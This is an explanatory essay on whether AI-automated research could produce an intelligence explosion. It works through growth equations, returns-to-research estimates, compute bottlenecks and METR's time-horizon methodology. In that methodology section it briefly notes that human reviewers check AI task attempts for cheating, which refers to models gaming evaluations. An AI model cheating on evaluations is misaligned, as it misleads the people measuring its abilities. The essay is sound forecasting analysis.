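β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the amount of labour stays the same, each doubling of *A* divides the percentage growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. To keep that rate steady, a laboratory needs about 64% more labour for every doubling of *A*, because 1.64^0.7 is also about 1.41. A fixed team of human researchers could therefore never sustain exponential progress under this equation.

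Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the compute available for running AI researchers, *C*, multiplied by how efficiently they use it, so L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

> dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = (δ × C^λ) × A^(1+λ−β)

If *C* is fixed, the part in brackets is constant and takes the place of *k*. The exponent is:

> p = 1 + λ − β

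So *p* is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently, when the returns to research, *r* = λ/β, are above 1. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, *p* is 1.2 and *r* is 1.4. Each doubling of *A* then makes the next one harder, and it would take 64% more labour to compensate, but doubling *A* also doubles the AI labour, which is more than enough.

*r* and *p* are always on the same side of 1, but only *p* determines how sharply progress accelerates. If λ were 0.35 and β 0.25, *r* would still be 1.4, but *p* would be 1.1, and *A* would have to double twice as many times for the pace of progress to double. The two are easy to confuse because the literature uses the letters inconsistently. Ord uses *r* for the exponent, while Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses *r* for the returns to research and gives *p* a third meaning.

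The derivation assumes that labour is the only input to research. Forethought's model adds the compute that researchers use to run experiments, and gives labour a weight, α (alpha), between 0 and 1. If the compute for experiments is fixed, λ × α replaces λ in both formulas. With α = 0.5, the same λ and β give r = 0.7 and p = 0.85, and progress slows down. Forethought's range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so current estimates leave it unclear whether AI is above or below the threshold.

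More compute for running AI researchers would raise *k* without changing *p*. Doubling *C* multiplies the speed of progress by 1.62 in the example, but an AI industry with *p* below 1 would still slow down afterwards unless its compute kept growing. Burtsev (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, using a reproduction number like the one in epidemiology. It compares how much an improvement in AI boosts later research with how much harder further progress becomes. If the number is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade. Applied to Jones's equation with AI labour, this number is the same as *r*. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the threshold has been crossed.

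### How long the hypotheses look alike

Suppose that *A* starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, gives an exact solution for exponents above 1. For *p* = 1.2 it is:

> A(t) = (5 / (5 − t))^5

where *t* is in years. As *t* approaches 5, the denominator approaches zero and *A* goes to infinity. The table compares this with an exponential and with *p* = 0.8, which would result if λ were 0.7 and β were 0.9.

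| Year | *A* if *p* = 0.8 | *A* if *p* = 1 | *A* if *p* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

With *p* = 1.2, the first doubling takes 7.8 months, about 17 days less than the 8.3 months it takes with a pure exponential. Each later doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, a factor of 2^(β−λ), so the next five take 6.8, 5.9, 5.1, 4.5 and 3.9 months. The doubling time halves only after five doublings, which take 2.5 years in total.

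Early data would barely separate these hypotheses, even if the measurements were good. The first doubling doesn't help, because nobody knows *k* beforehand, and an exponential with a growth rate of 107% would double in the same 7.8 months. The second doubling is 13% shorter than the first, but if each measured doubling time has an error of about 10%, their ratio has an error of about 14%, so the difference could easily be noise.

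Comparing the first doubling with the fifth is much more informative, because the first takes 7.8 months and the fifth takes 4.5, 43% less. But by the end of the fifth doubling, half of the five years have passed and *A* has risen 32-fold. *A* rises another 32-fold in the next 15 months, and 32-fold again in the 7.5 months after that.

These figures also assume that *k* stays constant, but companies keep buying compute and hiring people, which raises the growth rate even if *p* is below 1. Estimating *p* requires removing the effect of those inputs and then checking whether the percentage growth rate still rises with *A*.

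### Super-exponential growth without an asymptote

In the equation with A^p, any growth faster than exponential leads to infinity at a finite date. Mathematicians describe such a curve as having a vertical asymptote, a date that it approaches ever more steeply and never passes. Ord shows that the two properties come apart once one allows other equations. A counterexample is:

> dA/dt = A × log(A)

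The percentage growth rate is now log(*A*), which rises without limit as *A* rises, so growth is super-exponential. But *A* stays finite at every date. We can find how long *A* would take to reach infinity by dividing the climb from today's level into small steps. Each step takes a time equal to its size divided by the speed at that level. If these times add up to a finite total, the curve has a vertical asymptote at that time. They add up to five years for *A*^1.2 in the example, but for *A* × log(*A*) the speed rises slightly too slowly, and the total is infinite.

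Ord thinks an equation of this form could arise naturally. If *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log(A) because researchers benefit a little from one another's work, their total contribution is proportional to A × log(A). Kurzweil made a similar argument in a 2003 discussion with Vinge and Moravec, because he thought a network's value to each user grows only logarithmically with its size. He found exponents above 1 hard to justify and doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

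This growth can be fast even without an asymptote. Moravec solved a version that starts at *A* = 1 with the same initial growth rate of 100%, dA/dt = A × (1 + log A). After one year *A* is 5.6, after two it is about 600, and after three it is about 200 million. The curve with *p* = 1.2 has only reached 98 by then, and it overtakes Moravec's curve only in the last thousandth of a second before its asymptote at five years. We can therefore infer very little about how fast AI would improve over any observable period from whether its growth curve has an asymptote.

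In another of Ord's examples, an AI measure *A* grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, *A* would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with *t* in months, which is more than a thousandfold in the first year but finite at every date. Someone who considered only the A^p equation would instead conclude from those three months that *A* was heading for an asymptote.

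### Why generation time matters

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but AI development moves in steps, because a system can't help build its successor until it has been built itself. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time, and argues that whether there is an asymptote depends almost entirely on it.

If every generation takes a year and adds a finite amount to *A*, however large, then *A* can't reach infinity by any given date, because only finitely many generations can finish before it. For example, if the first four generations multiply *A* by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the average doubling time within each generation falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5, and *A* rises 32,768-fold in four years. This growth is super-exponential but has no asymptote, so a shrinking doubling time alone doesn't show that a process is heading for one.

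An asymptote requires infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. This happens in Chalmers's example, where each generation takes half as long as the one before. If generation n instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on), the total time grows without limit. A hundred generations take just over five years, and a thousand take seven and a half.

Ord proves that an asymptote occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and *A* grows without bound over successive generations. For example, if generation times shrink in proportion to 1/n, where *n* is the generation's number, no asymptote occurs even if each generation multiplies *A* by 2^A. If they shrink slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01, an asymptote occurs even if generation *n* adds just 1/n to *A*.

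Two earlier models, one from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) and one from Moravec, depend on shrinking intervals in this way. In both, AI labour speeds up the improvement of computers, which in turn speeds up the AI.

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can already redesign its scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools, in seconds. But this improves only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so the gains would probably run out quickly unless the model improved too. Better methods for the main training run take months to have an effect, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology would take decades.

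Training is the best-studied of these delays. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that training a leading model takes about three months, with one to two years between major releases. Developers can shorten a training run by using an efficiency gain to train an equally capable model faster, instead of a better model in the same time. Forethought estimates that software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles if no retraining is needed, and six times if it is, because one doubling goes into halving the training time. The worked example also needs five doublings, so with the same adjustment progress would still accelerate, but the asymptote would move from five years to six.

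The delay from retraining matters more if AI takes over research suddenly, before developers have time to shorten their training runs. In a simple simulation, Forethought started with a training run of 100 days and software that doubled about once a month. Simulated software progress went to infinity after about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it. The simulation with retraining leaves out improvements that don't need it, such as better prompts and more efficient ways of running a finished model.

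Burtsev also finds that a long development cycle limits how fast gains can compound, however quickly research proceeds within it. With a reproduction number of 1.4 and a one-year delay, a small gain over the expected path can grow by at most 40% a year. With a three-month delay, it could grow by 40% every three months, or almost fourfold over a year.

If generation time has a minimum, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases:

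1. Human researchers drive exponential progress.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so growth becomes super-exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. If each generation still improves *A* by the same factor, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. *A* approaches some upper limit and levels off.

Someone who took measurements only in the third phase would find steady exponential growth and might conclude that no explosion had happened.

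### What successive AI generations could reveal

These distinctions suggest recording both how long each generation takes and how much it improves on the last.

| Type of growth | What the record would show |
|---|---|
| Slower than exponential | Each generation brings a smaller improvement, or takes longer to bring the same one |
| Exponential | The same improvement factor and the same interval every time |
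| Super-exponential without an asymptote | The same interval, with ever larger factors |
| Super-exponential for a time, then exponential | The same factor, with intervals that shrink towards a minimum |
| Approaching an asymptote | The same factor, with intervals that shrink towards zero, for example by half each time |

Generations of 12, 6 and 3 months would fit either of the last two rows, which look the same until the intervals approach their minimum. Ord argues more generally that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, no measurements over a limited period can confirm or rule out an asymptote, because its existence depends on what happens at levels nobody has reached. A measured exponent above 1 is still evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is evidence against it. Ord would also look at whether the exponent is rising or falling, and at how far generation times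 could still shrink.

Release dates are an imperfect substitute for generation times. A company can release models twice as often by making each improvement half as large, and it can use a model internally for months before selling it. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it, in which a model learns from automatically checked answers.

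The choice of scale also affects what the record appears to show. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players, but Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A logarithmic AI score could likewise rise in a straight line while the underlying ability grew exponentially. Taking logarithms can hide super-exponential growth, but it can't hide an asymptote, because if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm.

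Other changes of scale can create or remove an asymptote. If an AI goes from making a mistake every 100 hours on average to every 1,000 hours and then to never, its average time between mistakes has gone to infinity, but its reliability on its tasks has only reached 100%. Ord thinks the same could happen with the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

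### What a prediction of infinity is good for

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot's *Doomsday* (1960) fitted a growth curve to two thousand years of human population data. The curve went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, but population growth has slowed instead.

The model nevertheless described population growth well for a long time. It corresponds to *p* = 2, so each doubling takes half of the time remaining before the asymptote. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, uses data up to 2023 and finds that growth began to follow such a curve around 1700, with the asymptote at 2030. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, notes that the population stopped fitting such a curve around 1970. On the 1960 curve, the population of 1970 would have doubled by about 1998. Sandberg also describes a later version of the model that removes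 the infinity by accounting for the limited speed of human reproduction, which has much the same effect as a minimum generation time.

Some economists choose equations that rule out explosive growth, on the grounds that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg objects that a simplified model doesn't have to hold forever and should be judged by how well it fits the past and the present. Theories of gravity also contain infinities, which physicists take as signs of where the theories stop applying, while still trusting their account of planetary orbits. Solomonoff likewise took the infinity in his own equations to mean that they would break down as the date of the infinity approached, but he still thought it very likely that the AI research community would grow at least a hundredfold first.

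The model's usefulness depends on how high the limit is. Suppose the worked example holds until *A* has risen about a thousandfold and then fails completely. That happens after 3.75 years, when the doubling time has fallen to about two months. The prediction of infinity in year five would be wrong, but the model would have correctly predicted ten doublings and their timing, which an exponential would not. If the limit were only a threefold rise, the model would fail within the first year.

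The slowdown could also begin well before the limit. Forethought assumes that *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.4, it drops to 1 after two-sevenths of the available doublings. With 35 doublings available, progress would speed up for the first ten and slow down for the other 25. This pattern of decline is a guess, and Forethought says it could easily be wrong in either direction.

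AI progress could also be dangerous without an asymptote. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve. Companies and governments would have just as little time to respond, even though the acceleration wouldn't be self-sustaining.

### More labour is not the same as more intelligence

The derivation of *p* used L = C × A, which treats a rise in efficiency as a rise in the number of researchers. If *A* doubles, the same compute runs twice as many copies of the AI, but each copy is no better at research. Ord therefore argues that models of this kind describe an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion. The equation can hold even if no AI becomes more intelligent than the first one that could do the research.

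Ord regards such a model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do best by pursuing both. Forethought tries to include this by converting gains in capability into extra copies. If a smarter model speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, it counts as one doubling of software. This keeps the equation simple, but the conversion rate is speculative.

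Any such conversion assumes that enough copies of a weaker researcher can replace a stronger one. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than one of the field's leading scientists. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion also requires the share of research tasks that AI can do to grow fast enough. A laboratory with a million copies still has to wait for people to do any task that no copy can do.

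## Estimating whether AI progress can sustain itself

The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The effort can come from people or machines, so researchers can try to estimate *r* from years when people did almost all of the work. Most estimates concern a software intelligence explosion, which would sustain itself with a fixed stock of computing hardware and a fixed human staff.

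### Output growth divided by input growth

In Jones's equation, extra research effort raises the percentage growth rate of software, and rising difficulty lowers it. If the growth rate stayed steady over some period, the two effects must have cancelled out, which gives a simple formula:

> r = doublings of algorithmic efficiency per year ÷ doublings of research effort per year

If efficiency triples every year (1.58 doublings) while research effort doubles, *r* is 1.58.

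*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) collects estimates of *r* from several fields. In image recognition, training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The research group Epoch AI compared this with growth in the number of people who published on both computer vision and deep learning, and estimated a median *r* of 1.4. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compared a median improvement of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives an *r* of about 4, though they advise treating that estimate with particular caution.

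They then adjust upwards. Better prompting, fine-tuning and supporting software multiply the gains from training, which might double *r*, and new capabilities not captured in efficiency figures might double it again. Their best guess for *r* is roughly 1 to 4. Davidson also adjusts downwards, because researchers may have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware, and fixed hardware would provide no new scales.

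For language models, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures effort by the number of published papers on language processing. It notes that this misses ideas from elsewhere, such as residual connections, which are part of today's language models but came from computer vision. A broader count including academia would probably show effort growing more slowly, which would raise *r*.

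| Field and measure of effort | Central *r* | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Computer vision, papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models, papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models, company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Epoch AI, as given by Tadepalli |
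| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | – | Eth and Davidson |
| AI software, for simulations | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Forethought |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but this is weaker evidence for self-sustaining progress than it seems, because almost every range includes 1 and the estimates are not independent. Forethought acknowledges that its paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same set of 2024 estimates.

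The two ends of these ranges lead to very different outcomes. Eth and Davidson consider a scenario in which AI has taken over the research and software first doubles in a month. With *r* = 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year, so progress could look dramatic for a while even as it was slowing down.

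### How fast AI is becoming more efficient

Estimates of efficiency growth vary even more than estimates of *r*. The table divides several of them by the same growth in research effort, based on Tadepalli's figure for staff growth at leading AI companies of about 2.4-fold a year.

| Measurement | Yearly efficiency gain | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model training, counting only gains that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
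| Image classification, training | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Training a model to match GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Training across 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Running openly available models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| All of model development, highest estimate | 10-fold | 2.7 |

The GPT-2 figure and the tenfold estimate come from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the relevant data. The others are in Tadepalli's paper.

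The first row comes from an experiment by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old types of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency, but a factor of about 2,700 came from changes that help more as models get larger. Only a factor of 2.6 over eleven years was independent of scale. If past gains depended this much on growing hardware, an explosion on fixed hardware looks much harder. But the factor of 2.6 probably understates the gains possible in an explosion that starts today, because companies already have enough compute to benefit from new methods that work better at larger scale.

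Most of these figures concern training, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run a finished model. Training and running efficiency may improve at similar rates. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI analysis of image recognition in which efficiency doubled every 16 months for training and every 15 months for running. But that analysis covers only one field, and the evidence on running language models covers only a few benchmarks and about a year and a half.

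### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli's model divides AI progress, which a single *r* treats as one quantity, into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research output a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Each has its own returns, and an explosion requires both returns to be above 1. The model counts doing the same task better as efficiency because it assumes that, within a task, higher quality and lower compute use are interchangeable.

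Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and AI can do half of the tasks. If AI becomes so efficient that its half takes almost no resources, all 1,000 people can move to the other half, but the research still depends on their finishing it. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far one task can make up for another, the laboratory's research capacity rises at most about sixfold. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. More efficient AI therefore eventually stops adding to research capacity unless the share of tasks that need humans keeps shrinking.

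Suppose instead that the AI becomes more capable but no more efficient. The laboratory's compute supplies as much work as another 1,000 researchers. Teaching the AI new tasks spreads the same amount of work over more of the research, so total capacity can never exceed that of 2,000 researchers. Progress then slows because ideas keep getting harder to find.

To estimate the returns to efficiency, Tadepalli pools four of the measurements in the table above, giving half the weight to the cost of running openly available models and splitting the rest evenly among the scale-independent gains, the 231 language models and image classification. The pooled efficiency gain is 2.5-fold a year, and dividing by staff growth gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Leaving out the scale-independent figure and keeping the relative weights of the others would raise the estimated returns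 to about 1.26.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli infers its growth from the time horizon, in four steps:

1. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, on tasks collected by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI.
2. About 46% of that growth came from better software and the rest from more training compute.
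3. The spread of task lengths in METR's collection suggests that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.
4. Dividing the resulting growth by the growth in research staff, and allowing for how far tasks can replace one another, gives returns to capability of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

The third step depends on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour would cut the returns from 3.45 to about 1.4, as would assuming that no research task can make up for another at all. Making both changes would reduce them to about 0.5, so capability isn't guaranteed to clear the threshold, although it has a wider margin than efficiency.

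Tadepalli then drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that reflect the published evidence. The returns for capability and efficiency both exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. Only the returns for capability did so in 37%, only those for efficiency in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of draws.

Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. Knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%, and the rest depends on how the inputs combine. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

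The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the compute needed for training new models and for experiments, either of which could stop an explosion that the model allows. If AI became better than any human at choosing research directions, an explosion would be easier, but the model would count this only as an efficiency gain on that task. The model also assumes that some work can always be done only by humans, so it can't describe what would happen after full automation.

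### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, and in a software intelligence explosion the compute for those tests stays fixed while AI labour grows rapidly. Whether progress continues depends on how well labour can replace compute, for instance by designing better experiments or discarding bad ideas before testing them.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If compute became 1% cheaper relative to labour, a cost-conscious company would increase its compute per worker by σ%. At σ = 0, the company needs the two in a fixed ratio whatever their prices, as a taxi firm needs one driver per car on the road. At σ = 2, the company would use four times as much compute per worker if the relative price of compute halved.

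The next table shows the research capacity of a laboratory with fixed compute, as a multiple of today's, assuming labour and compute start out equally important.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | Unlimited |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below 1, adding labour can raise research capacity only up to a limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as software improves that even a fixed team of humans would speed up indefinitely. They find this fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough for the usual threshold of *r* = 1 to apply.

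To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 company-years of data, from between 2014 and 2024, on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They compared each company's research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The comparison gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute look like good substitutes.

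Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Whitfill and Wu therefore add each company's training compute to the comparison. After this adjustment, research compute per employee hardly varies with the price of labour relative to compute, and the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour and compute cannot substitute for each other at all.

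So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the scarce input is compute or large experiments. The second idea is closer to how many researchers describe their work, but its estimate is less reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments each company could run, although the method requires that number to be observed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the close fit is unsurprising. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, which puts 90% of research and development compute into experiments and 10% into final training runs.

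Ho and Whitfill also consider a middle case, σ = 1. As in Forethought's model, they multiply *r* by the weight of labour in research, which they put at about one third based on labour's share of research spending. This cuts their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. All of their central estimates fall below 1 in this case.

Even under a hard ceiling, software progress could speed up greatly. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a case equivalent to σ ≈ 0.83, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. Each month would then bring two and a half years' worth of improvements, although the acceleration would not sustain itself.

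A commenter on Davidson's post objected that the ratio of labour to compute in AI research has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this compelling against the simple version of the bottleneck argument, but less so against the version with large experiments. Eth and Davidson had suggested that more efficient algorithms could ease the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu reply that the same improvements make the leading model better, so an experiment that matches it needs as much compute as before. On their account, compute would be less of a bottleneck if AI became better than people at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, but nobody has yet measured whether it can.

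### The objection from diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are made, just as a pond gets harder to fish once the easy fish are caught. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on it. Having AI do the research wouldn't remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problems that are left.

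The usual reply is that *r* already accounts for this. Ideas can get much harder to find while *r* stays well above 1, as happened in semiconductors, the field Thorstad uses to illustrate declining productivity. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. Keeping that up took 18 times as much research, or about four doublings, so *r* was about 5. If chips had been able to do their own research as well as people could, each doubling would have supplied far more extra research effort than the next doubling required.

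This reply answers the claim that diminishing returns alone rule out an explosion, but not Thorstad's point about duration. A high *r* over one stretch of history is weak evidence of what *r* will be after software has improved a millionfold, and the hypothesis Thorstad attacks requires growth to stay fast until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Eth and Davidson agree that *r* must eventually fall as software approaches physical limits, but see no reason for those limits to lie just above the human level, since humans were merely the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science.

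Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck can limit how much a whole process speeds up. If nine tenths of the process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't change, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to cause "growth spurts" for this reason. AI may be best at improvements that are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster on the same chips. But code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast, and after that progress depends on parts of the work where AI helps less.

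Thorstad also doubts that better hardware and software make machines proportionally more intelligent. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. An explosion in the number of AI researchers avoids this objection because none of them has to get smarter, but Tadepalli doubts that many mediocre researchers can replace one excellent one.

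Thorstad argues that the intelligence explosion hypothesis is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, and estimates of *r* that straddle 1 don't provide it. But these estimates also don't justify Thorstad's view that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, at least for an explosion that lasts ten or twenty doublings before it fades.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

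An *r* above 1 describes what would happen if AI supplied the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how strong the feedback is while people still do much of the work. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, and trace one trip round the loop:

1. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points.
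2. Each extra point makes AI research more productive by some percentage.
3. They take *r* to be about 1, because efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. Progress then sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research productivity.

AI progress can sustain its own acceleration only if each point raises research productivity by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the speed-ups AI engineers report that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents launched. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research productivity by about half. They conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

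The conclusion depends heavily on the third step. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in the highest estimate, *r* is about 2.1 and the required gain drops to about 7% per point, below the present 9%. In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the second step the most uncertain and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

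Tadepalli asks where present trends would lead in the long run as AI takes over more and more tasks, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself, so their results don't contradict each other. Better data on efficiency could change both answers.

### What companies could publish

AI companies already have most of the missing figures. The list below draws mainly on the requests that Cunningham and colleagues make.

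| Figure | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Training compute of each model since 2024 | How fast training efficiency is growing |
| Compute needed to run the leading models at a fixed level of performance | Tadepalli's returns to efficiency |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, separate from other staff | How fast human research effort is growing |
| Spending on running AI for research | How much of the effort AI supplies (no public data exist) |
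| Spending on experiments, by type and year | Whether experiments are becoming the bottleneck |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | How strongly better AI speeds up research |

Past figures alone probably can't show how well labour replaces compute, because companies increased both at once. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, though only a few organisations could afford the largest tests.

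Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper alternative, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. If managers expected 10% more progress from doubling either alone but 80% more from doubling both, researchers and compute would be poor substitutes for each other. Managers could be wrong, but even a rough answer would be useful because existing estimates of σ range from 0 to 2.6.

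### Mistakes in reading the estimates

Tadepalli's 49% is the share of random draws that met both conditions, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs, and it assumes that the model is correct. Someone who accepted the 49% but thought there was an even chance that experiment compute would block the process would put the probability of an explosion at about 25%. Someone who expected AI to develop superhuman research judgement might put it well above 49%. Tadepalli warns that the data are too noisy to support a precise probability.

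People also mistake falling prices for rising efficiency. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Putting that rate into the formula with the same staff growth as before gives an *r* of about 3, compared with 1.4 for the efficiency gain on science questions. But prices also fall because chips improve, companies compete, and developers spend more on training to make models cheaper to run. With fixed hardware, chips would stop improving, and the extra training would compete with research for compute.

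A third mistake, which will matter more as AI does more of the research, is to count only human staff. This underestimates the growth in research effort and so overestimates *r*. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency triples in a year while human staff grows 2.4-fold and total effort, including AI, grows fourfold, counting only people gives an *r* of about 1.3, while including AI gives 0.8.

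## Reading capability trends from language-model evaluations

Estimates of *r* compare how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. Evaluations of finished models are a more direct check, because a self-sustaining acceleration should make successive models improve at a rising rate. Most arguments about whether this is happening rely on one of two measures, METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

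### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete each task as quickly as they can.
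2. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would.
3. It connects an AI model to software tools and has it attempt each task six times. A program scores every attempt.
4. Human reviewers check suspicious attempts for cheating.
5. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones.
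6. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and does the same for 80%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the equation for the curve. In slightly different notation, it is:

> log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a person. The number *b* determines how much the chance of success falls each time the task length doubles. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b).

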